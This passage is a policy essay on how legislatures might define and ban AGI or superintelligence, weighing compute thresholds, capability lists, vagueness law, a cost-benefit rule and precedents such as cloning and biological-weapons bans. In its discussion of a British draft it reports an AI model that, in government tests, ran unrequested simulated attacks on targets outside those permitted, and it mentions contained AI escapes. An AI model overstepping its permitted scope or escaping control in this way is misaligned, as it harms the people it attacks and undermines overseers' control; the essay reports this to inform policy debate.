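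A company can get round the threshold more directly by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced with the help of its large reasoning model R1, to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The small model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition. By the same formula, the Qwen model's original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the distillation added well under 1%. A law could count the computation that produced the examples, but it would be harder to justify counting the whole training of the larger model, which may belong to another company, against everyone who trains a model on its output.

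### Would a list of dangerous abilities work better?

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a corporate lawyer argues that a ban cannot define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction. No court could apply such a law until the outcome had happened, and after extinction there would be no courts. She wants legislators to forbid specific abilities that would come before that outcome, such as replicating autonomously or acquiring resources at scale, and to make developers liable regardless of intent.

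This argument is weaker against the two bans than against the slogans she criticises. Both bans cover what a system *can* do, so in principle a prosecutor could act before it has harmed anyone. But the only conclusive way to show that an AI can overthrow a government is to let it try, and without that, experts have to guess what would happen. Her argument therefore shows that a harm test needs something more measurable beside it, which the British draft provides with its precursor skills.

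Her model is nuclear arms control, and she cites 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are less like prohibitions than she suggests. The first two are quantities that international inspectors use to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports. They are still good examples of measurable limits. But unlike the mass of plutonium, which is the same in every laboratory, a model's success at replicating depends on what the testers give it to start with. Physics also explains why the amount of plutonium matters, while no comparable theory connects a score on a replication test with a system's ability to take over a country.

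Readers of the post raised the opposite worry, that a precise list invites evasion. One compared it to the former American ban on "assault weapons", which listed particular models and features. The reader argued that much of the ban concerned how a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The same reader wanted a long list of forbidden AI activities with a catch-all at the end, so that anyone who found an unlisted route to superintelligence would also be breaking the law. The lawyer replied that whatever the text says, companies will tell their own lawyers to find a way around it.

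A catch-all would make evasion harder, but it would bring back the vagueness that the list was meant to remove. As a compromise, the British draft lets the home secretary add skills to the list if Parliament approves. Developers would then know what the law forbids, though the list could lag behind the technology. According to the reader who proposed the catch-all, university researchers added similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

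The lawyer conceded that her claim about others' proposals was probably too broad, after another reader pointed out that many of them restrict computing power instead. She accepts that a limit on chips would be workable, though imperfect. More broadly, she worries that policymakers will choose compute thresholds by default because they are easy to measure, and that companies will then design their models to stay under them.

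### Is GPT-6 Astra already illegal?

OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks GPT-6 Astra may be AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this within days, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), and ARC Prize Foundation said it was not calling Astra AGI either. Neither ban uses the term "AGI", so a court would have to apply the following definitions rather than settle this dispute, assuming the law was in force and covered OpenAI's work.

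| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar, 3 September) | Probably |
| "Exceeds" humans across most domains (23 September) | Uncertain |
| Able to destroy or disempower humanity (23 September) | No, on published evidence |
| Able to damage British security by defeating state authorities (UK draft) | Uncertain |
| At least 10²⁵ training operations (Sanders bill's pause; the EU's presumption is similar) | Almost certainly |
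| More than 10²⁶ training operations (S. 2938) | Probably |
| Has a precursor skill, in cyberattack (UK draft) | Yes |

Astra's results in mathematics are far beyond almost any person's. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It is much less clear that OpenAI's systems beat people at long tasks. In September, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A court that treated mathematics, programming and factual knowledge as separate domains might find that Astra exceeds people in most domains. It might well find otherwise if it also counted learning on the job, managing a long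 project and judging other people's motives.

The British harm test is the most awkward for OpenAI. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A prosecutor could argue that such a model can also break into police and intelligence systems, and so subvert those services. OpenAI could answer that breaking into an organisation falls far short of stopping it from doing its job, and that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The second answer is weaker because the test depends on what the system can do, and somebody who removed the safeguards would have the same model.

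The draft's application to precursor skills is much less open to argument. The British AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on software suppliers outside the permitted targets, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No human directed those attacks, so they meet the draft's requirement that the skill be independent. Having the skill is not itself an offence. But OpenAI's move from its "High" to its "Critical" level is good evidence of a material improvement, from which a court would presume that the work created a substantial risk of superintelligence.

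The compute entries are less certain than they look, because OpenAI does not routinely publish how much computation it uses in training. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Astra very probably took at least as many.

The Standard adds that the Sanders bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. If the bill's text is that broad, it could cover Astra and any good programming assistant, because AI researchers write a lot of code.

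### A quarter of Anthropic's research

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. British prosecutors would want to know whether this is the automated research that the draft forbids.

A quarter of a leading company's research is probably "substantial", as the offence requires. Claude probably also influences the aims or methods of the work it leads. If so, it would be acting with "material autonomy" under the draft, unless a person had specified or approved those aims or methods "in advance of each material stage".

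Suppose two teams at the company both let Claude lead a project to make training cheaper. In the first, Claude proposes five experiments, an engineer reads the plans and picks two, and Claude shows her its next plan before going further. In the second, an engineer gives Claude the goal on Monday, Claude designs and runs forty experiments, and she checks the results on Friday. Only the second team would be breaking the law, though both can truthfully say that Claude led the work under human supervision.

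The 26% figure therefore cannot show whether Anthropic would be guilty. Investigators would need a record of who approved what and when, and they would have to decide what counts as a "material stage". If Claude is halfway through an approved experiment and changes how it measures success, the change could count as a new stage or as a detail. A court would probably not rely on the percentage anyway, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

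OpenAI might have more trouble with this clause, because the draft defines automated research as an *objective*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also stressed that "people still set our research priorities", but that would not keep it outside the clause if its systems chose the methods without approval. The draft also mistakenly defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which contains the definition, instead of subsection (2). A court could probably correct such an obvious error, but Parliament should correct it first.

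The American sponsors seem to intend something narrower. Casar says their bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. If that means research with no human input, the bill might not cover even the second team, since a person chose the goal and checked the results.

### Could a developer know that it was breaking the law?

People should be able to find out what criminal law forbids before they act. US courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that lets the authorities enforce it arbitrarily. British courts can interpret an Act of Parliament narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal offences to be clear, but they cannot strike it down.

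*Johnson v. United States* (2015) helps show how the Sanders definition might fare in court. The US Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. The court said it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

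A judge in an AI case would have a real system to examine, which helps the government. But to rule on whether the system could disempower humanity, the judge would have to imagine events with no precedent and decide how likely they must be for the law to apply. The comparison with humans has a similar weakness as long as nobody knows which humans or domains count. The bill's prison sentences apply to people who act recklessly, and American courts tolerate vague wording more readily when the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. The LessWrong lawyer's proposal for liability regardless of intent would remove that protection, so it would be fair only with the precise thresholds she also wants.

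AI companies can also cope with some legal uncertainty better than most defendants. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that only pharmacists could sell, although the definition of a medicine was unclear at the edges. The court expected people in business to take legal advice and weigh the risks of their trade carefully. A company that spends billions of pounds on a training run can afford that advice. But its lawyers could not be confident about whether its next model would be able to "circumvent" the police, because neither they nor the engineers would know what the model could do until it existed.

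The British draft reduces this problem a little. The home secretary may publish tests and thresholds that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement in a precursor skill. A developer could run the tests during training and stop when the results came close to a threshold, but it could still face prosecution after staying below every threshold. Making the thresholds conclusive would give clear notice, but companies would then have good reason to train their models right up to them.

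### Using a measure of AGI as a legal test

Researchers have proposed several measures of AGI that a legislature might borrow. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", is superintelligence, which outperforms everyone.

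The scheme would improve on both bans in one respect, because it separates performance from generality. A chess program that beats every human would be superhuman but narrow, so it would not count as superintelligence. A legislature could also make clear whether it meant to ban AGI by choosing a level. But the scheme leaves the list of tasks to later work. To apply the 50th percentile, a judge would need that list and scores from a sample of skilled adults on each task.

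*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a percentage score, which is closer to a legal test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten areas, each worth 10%, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. Marcus, who doubts that Astra is AGI, was one of the paper's many authors.

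If a statute forbade any system that scores 100%, a developer could comply by leaving out an ability. A system with perfect marks in everything except sight and hearing would score 80%, and it could still hack, plan and persuade in writing. A system without long-term memory could score up to 90%, and a customer could partly make up for the gap by connecting it to a database. If Parliament set the limit at 80% to prevent this, the law would also catch harmless systems, such as one that reaches 80% by seeing and hearing very well but reasons poorly. The score gives each ability equal weight, which is reasonable for describing how human-like a mind is but makes less sense in a criminal law, where planning an attack ought to count for more than recognising a tune.

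Any score also depends on the quality of the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of its problems, even though mathematicians had carefully written and checked them. A defendant facing prison would be entitled to challenge every question and every choice the testers made. If a law had set a limit of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been legal with one set of software and illegal with the other. A score would be safer as a reason to send in inspectors, who could examine the abilities the test had missed.

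## Why legislate before AGI exists, and did earlier advance bans work?

A legislature that waited until somebody had built an undisputed AGI could define it much better, because it would have a real system to examine, but it might no longer be able to do much to control the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government can restrain it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are obvious, but people and businesses depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

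AI regulators have already run into the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism* (2018), an essay critical of pre-emptive regulation, notes that the writer John Frank Weaver urged governments in 2014 to regulate AI "early and often". A law passed that year would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The law's drafters would probably have been thinking about self-driving cars. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

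Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the effects of new technologies and recommended choices that people could easily correct. He did not conclude that governments should ban new technologies early. Genus and Stirling list some of his advice, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units of production to a few very large ones. Frontier AI fits this advice poorly, since a handful of companies depend on enormous, specialised data centres. But a permanent ban also closes off options, so his advice favours a ban only if a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to build.

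### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Alex Sobel argues that if a company builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". If he is right, a parliament can repeal a ban that came too early but cannot recall a superintelligence built before it acted.

The history of pollution control gives some support to the argument for legislating early. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of such cases, counts this pattern as a success only if the environment can recover. Late regulation works when the damage stops growing after the law takes effect. An AI system that copied itself faster than people could find the copies would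 not meet that condition.

Sobel states as certain something that nobody has shown. As far as is publicly known, people contained the escapes of 2026, but this is weak reassurance because he is worried about much more capable systems. A more serious problem is that delay can also do permanent harm. If an AI system would have found a cancer treatment in 2031 and a ban postpones the discovery to 2036, patients whom the treatment would have saved will die in the meantime. Sobel could reply that humanity would still get the treatment eventually, whereas it might never get it after a total loss of control. That reply works for a ban lasting a few years, but less well for the permanent ban in the Sanders bill.

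### Laws take years

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about 40 months after the Commission proposed it, and its first bans took effect six months later. METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double ten times in 40 months, a 1,024-fold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when a bill was proposed, their successors could do thousand-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work, when the law came into force.

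The extrapolation is shaky. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could currently confirm that a model does thousand-hour tasks. Over the longer period since 2019, the doubling time has been roughly seven months, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). That gives fewer than six doublings in 40 months, or about fiftyfold growth. Even at that rate, legislators would be voting on a law drafted for models that could do an hour's work when the models on sale could do more than a week's.

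Parliaments can legislate quickly. In November 2001 a British court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to implant one in a woman. In March 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. A legislature that can act within weeks of a warning has less need to act years ahead.

But the cloning law was easy to write because its central prohibition is a single sentence, and no British industry stood to lose money from it. The coronavirus law was long and complicated, but officials had already drafted much of it for an influenza pandemic, and the emergency was plain to everyone. A ban on superintelligence is hard to define and has opponents, so Parliament could move quickly only if somebody had already drafted it. This is a good reason to write bills now, but less clearly a reason to pass them.

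How much a 40-month delay matters depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts differ widely. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks his company may already have built it. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than Metaculus requires of "weakly general" AI. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

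A bill proposed in October 2026 that moved at the EU's pace would come into force in February 2030. That is 18 months after the earlier Metaculus date, more than two and a half years before the later one, and about twenty years before the experts' median.

Both sides can use this spread. Supporters of early bans point out that nobody can rule out the near dates, so waiting for agreement could mean waiting too long. Opponents point out that if AGI arrives in 2050, a ban passed now would be over twenty years old, and its drafters would have understood AGI about as well as legislators in 2002 understood chatbots. The public would also have lived with the ban's drawbacks all that time. Parliament would have to hurry if everyone agreed on 2029, and would have time to learn more first if everyone agreed on 2050. The wide range of forecasts is a reason to prefer a law that legislators must regularly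 renew over one that is permanent from the start.

### Do growing industries become harder to restrain?

Successful technologies gain defenders. By the time AGI is close, AI companies will have more employees and investors, and hospitals and banks will not easily manage without their products. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an imbalance that makes restrictions even harder to pass. An innovation's benefits tend to come immediately and go to identifiable people, who will lobby to keep them, while its harms tend to come later and be spread over everybody, so few people have a strong enough reason to lobby against them.

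The article also discusses fisheries, following work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without the stock collapsing, and political pressure encourages officials to resolve the doubt in favour of a bigger catch. Similarly, if a model did moderately well on a capability evaluation for self-replication, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have a motive to read the result as harmless.

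The same article gives reasons to doubt that industries always become harder to regulate as they grow. Advocates of pollution controls often lost the first round or two but tended to win later. As an industry grew, it became easier to argue that its harms were large enough to matter, and engineers showed that controls were affordable. AI companies may be provoking opposition at a similar rate. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Michigan in 2026 partly because voters feared data centres.

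Winning later helps little if the harm is irreversible, so this argument for early action depends heavily on the previous one about mistakes. A less political version is that frontier AI may be easier to regulate now, while only a few companies can train the largest models. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed nuclear power unexpectedly well, partly because its dangers are concentrated in a few facilities run by technically competent organisations. If the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps halving every eight months or so, many more organisations will eventually be able to build what only the leaders can build now, and a regulator might have hundreds of developers to watch. On the other hand, the article finds that risks are especially hard to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which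 describes AGI rather well. Waiting might allow a clearer definition, although developers might be harder to find by then.

### Has anyone asked the public?

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Sanders told a forum in Washington that the public has had "virtually no input" into the development of AI. The political theorist Elke Schwarz made a similar complaint in Vox's 2023 article *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, saying that people discuss how to make AGI safe when they could be saying that they do not need it. On this view, legislators should act before AGI exists because otherwise a few companies will settle the question by building it.

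Polls show large majorities for restraint, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed.

The survey also made the same voters choose between policies. One option was to make it illegal, for the time being, to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones. This ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation of AI developers. It lost by 66% to 21% against "regulatory guardrails", a milder policy that would require safety measures to stop AI from evading human control, among other things. Most of the ban's supporters apparently wanted some kind of regulation, not necessarily a ban.

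Other polls combine several proposals in one question. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably, "with strong public support"; 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed and 24% were not sure. Another statement opposed designing AI systems that could self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It drew 76% agreement, but voters who objected only to AI-controlled nuclear weapons could not say so separately. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill. They backed it by 68% to 25%, but the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent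 ban.

Almost none of these polls cover AGI separately from superintelligence. One exception is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In its survey of 2,000 adults, 17% thought nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, and 40% wanted development to stop until someone could show it was safe and controllable. The combined 57% is slightly below the 64% who gave equivalent answers about superhuman AI. It would be useful for an independent pollster to repeat the question.

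Polls by news organisations show that the public is worried about AI but less keen to ban it. Politico found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China, though they also wanted development to slow down. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

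These polls are all American, so they are a poor guide to what British voters want from Sobel's bill. Even in the United States, they show much clearer support for human control than for a ban on development. The democratic argument does not require a ban. If Congress fully debated superintelligence and voted to allow it, Sanders would have lost, but the public would have had its say through its representatives.

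### A simple rule for deciding

One way to see what the two sides disagree about is to write down the conditions under which an early ban is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable system before a later law could act. Let *r* be the share of that risk that an early ban would remove, *D* the damage such a system would do, and *C* the cost of the ban, including any benefits it delays. An early ban pays if

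p × r × D > C

*p* excludes any disaster that a later law would have prevented anyway, since preventing those isn't a benefit of the early ban. *r* is less than 100% because some developers would break the law and others would be in countries without one.

The figures below are illustrative. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so the believer in early bans expects damage worth about nine years of world output, and the sceptic expects damage worth just under one year.

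| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an uncontrollable system before a later law (*p*) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | 50% | 10% |
| Damage (*D*) | $1,000 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected benefit (*p × r × D*) | $50 trillion | $0.01 trillion |
| Cost of the ban (*C*) | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 10 | 0.001 |

The two results differ by a factor of 10,000. The disagreement over *p* accounts for a factor of 100, *D* for 10, *r* for 5 and *C* for 2. With these numbers, agreeing on the cost of a ban would still leave the results a factor of 5,000 apart.

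The probability makes the most difference, but evidence about *p* alone would not persuade this sceptic. If she accepted the believer's 10%, the expected benefit would rise to $1 trillion, still a tenth of the cost. She thinks the ban would remove so little of the risk that it would break even only if an uncontrollable system were certain to come. The believer would also have to show her that the ban would be more effective than she thinks.

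The believer's case for an early ban depends on legislatures being slow. Suppose that once a clear warning appears, the risk of an uncontrollable system is 3% a year until a law takes effect. If passing the law takes 40 months, *p* is just under 10%. If it takes four months, *p* is about 1%, which is the break-even point for an early ban under the believer's other figures. If a parliament could reliably respond in four months, most of the reason to legislate in advance would disappear.

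There is no agreed way to estimate *p*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% would mean about 3.5% in 40 months. But he also said that the risk from present models is low, so an even spread probably overstates the risk in the early years. Collingridge would have objected to any such calculation, because he thought that people make decisions about new technologies in ignorance, with no reliable probabilities to multiply. The rule is still useful for finding where two people disagree, even if neither should trust the answer to one decimal place.

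### When the damage is so large that it decides everything

Some supporters of a ban would say that the believer's figure for *D* is absurdly low, because human extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If a ban lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, it would save 10,000 lives on average. This reasoning would justify a ban on almost anything, as long as somebody could describe how it might lead to extinction.

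The same calculation works equally well against the ban. An opponent could claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that the ban dooms humanity, because it delays the AI system that would have deflected an asteroid. No experiment could establish which of these two tiny chances is larger. Once *D* is big enough, the rule's result depends mostly on which improbable story its user thought of first. Philosophers call a related puzzle "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from Pascal by promising him an astronomically large reward.

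A more sensible test includes extinction but counts only people alive today. Valuing each of about 8 billion lives at $1 million gives damage of $8,000 trillion. The sceptic, keeping her other figures, would then support the ban only if *p* were above 1.25%. Her own estimate is 0.1%, so she would still oppose it, but now a believable amount of evidence could change her mind. Future generations may well matter morally, but it is a bad sign if the argument for a criminal law fails without them.

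### What happened to earlier bans?

Governments have banned several technologies before they were widely used. In one case, the weapons already existed but had not yet become a normal part of warfare. The success of these bans seems to depend on whether drafters could define the technology, whether a breach would be visible, and whether anyone stood to profit from one.

| Ban | Definable? | Visible? | Commercially attractive? | Result |
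|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons (1995) | Yes, by purpose | Mostly, once an army used them | Little | Largely held |
| Environmental warfare (1977) | Roughly | Uncertain, since storms occur naturally | No | No confirmed breach, but hardly tested |
| Human reproductive cloning (from the late 1990s) | Yes | Only with a genetic test | Little | No confirmed birth |
| Editing inherited genes (from the 1990s) | Yes | Only with a genetic test | Some, and growing | One known breach, in 2018 |
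| Biological weapons (1972) | Only by purpose | No | No, though armies wanted them | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale |
| Overland supersonic flight in the US (1973) | Yes, by speed | Yes, everyone below hears it | Yes | Held for over fifty years |
| AGI | Poorly | Large data centres are, abilities are not | Extremely | |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for weapons. In October 1995 governments added a protocol to the CCW, the convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. It forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows range-finders and other military lasers even if they blind someone by accident. Armies wanted the forbidden kind. The American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese arms company was advertising a portable one. The Pentagon cancelled its programme the month the protocol was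 adopted, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. However, armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because soldiers already had many other ways to disable an enemy.

The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, has an even cleaner record but is weaker evidence that advance bans work. It forbids the hostile use of techniques that change the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The United States had spent five years seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to wash out enemy supply routes with rain. But nobody has since learned to steer hurricanes, so the convention has had little to prevent. If AGI turned out to be decades away, a ban passed in 2026 would look equally successful until then.

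Many countries banned reproductive cloning within a few years of 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Nobody has proved the birth of a cloned human. Technical difficulty only partly explains this, since scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Hardly anyone seems to want a cloned child badly enough to take the risks, and most people who need help to have a baby have better options.

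In 1997 the Council of Europe opened for signature the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that forbids deliberately changing the genes people pass on to their descendants. Scientists turned CRISPR into a cheap and precise gene-editing tool 15 years later, but the treaty's wording did not need to change because it describes the result, not the tool. Drafters of an AI law might do well to copy this approach. A ban on unauthorised self-replication could still work if another technology replaced language models, while a compute threshold probably would not.

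In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. China had ministry rules against this, but no criminal offence that clearly covered it. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. A later amendment to the criminal law, in force since 2021, specifically forbids implanting edited embryos. The authorities learned of the births after a journalist found his plans in a register of clinical trials and he publicised the results himself, so a more secretive scientist might never have been caught.

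His case can support either side. The prohibition didn't stop him, but it made him an outcast, and no wave of edited babies followed. Demand for gene editing may be growing, though. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe. And if one company built an uncontrollable AI system, it might not matter that all its competitors obeyed the law.

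The ban on biological weapons is the worst precedent. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which opened for signature in 1972, but then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the leak until 1992. The convention provides for no routine inspections, and inspectors might have struggled anyway, because a fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon can also grow it for a vaccine. Data centres pose a similar problem, because a building that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that trains a permitted model.

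The ban on supersonic flight over the United States is the only one of these that held even though companies could have made a good deal of money by breaking it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it in 1973, after surveys showed that people found the aircraft too noisy, according to Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. Airlines could not have hidden a violation, because people on the ground would have heard the sonic boom.

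But the rule banned supersonic speed when the problem was noise. A quiet supersonic airliner would have been as illegal as a loud one, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet one. The FAA had acknowledged in 1973 that the rule might change as technology improved, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). But it was not until 2018 that Congress told the agency to modernise its policies, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban by 3 December. The FAA missed that deadline and nearly seven months later had only proposed a repeal. Under that proposal, aircraft could fly at supersonic speed if the boom reaching the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with roughly 2 for Concorde.

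Test flights that helped to justify lifting the ban took place in February 2025, when the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small jet faster than sound without the boom reaching the ground. The technique relies on the atmosphere bending the sound upwards. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 to allow such flights, and the FAA hopes to finish its rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). If the FAA meets that date, repeal will have taken about two years from the president's order, even with the White House and the House of Representatives in favour.

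This weakens Sobel's case a little, since it relies on Parliament being able to undo a mistaken ban. Parliament can do that, but it may not do so quickly. Writing measurable conditions for repeal into the ban itself would help. The FAA can test a sonic boom against a figure of 0.11. The Future of Life Institute's condition for lifting its proposed ban, broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, has no comparable figure, and scientists might disagree for years about whether it had been met.

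AGI would be difficult to ban because it is harder to define than a supersonic jet, its abilities are as easy to hide as a weapons laboratory's purpose, and companies want it far more than anyone wanted blinding lasers. However, training the largest models takes huge buildings, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a large training run is much harder to conceal than a fermenter used to make biological weapons. This will help governments enforce a ban for as long as dangerous systems need so much computation.

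Narrower prohibitions have better precedents. A ban on letting AI decide a nuclear launch would resemble the ban on blinding lasers, because drafters could define the act fairly precisely, no company would lose a large market, and armed forces have alternatives. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a breach, but the same was true of gene editing, where people have mostly obeyed the law. A ban on AGI, by contrast, would require some of the world's richest companies to give up the product they were founded or reorganised to build.

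## What would early prohibitions cost, and would narrower rules do better?

A ban on AGI would have drawbacks for patients and scientists, as well as for the companies that hope to sell it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, raised this objection as soon as Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science and lower costs for families. He calls the benefits "already tangible" and says many of the worst risks "remain speculative".

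Computer security offers good recent evidence of the benefits. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which looks for security flaws and works out how to exploit them. OpenAI says its researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Sobel's bill, as ControlAI drafted it, would probably have made it a crime to train this model in Britain, because the training deliberately improved a precursor skill. The flaws would then have stayed unfixed until someone else, possibly a criminal, found them.

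How much medicine would lose depends on what the law forbids. The pause in the Sanders bill would not affect specialised tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training AlphaFold took well under a thousandth of the computation at which the pause begins. The pause is more likely to affect general-purpose models that read the literature and plan experiments. Laboratories could keep using the models already on sale, but they would have to wait for better ones.

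### Treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for milder policies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse. They instead favor reducing uncertainty about the risks and building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

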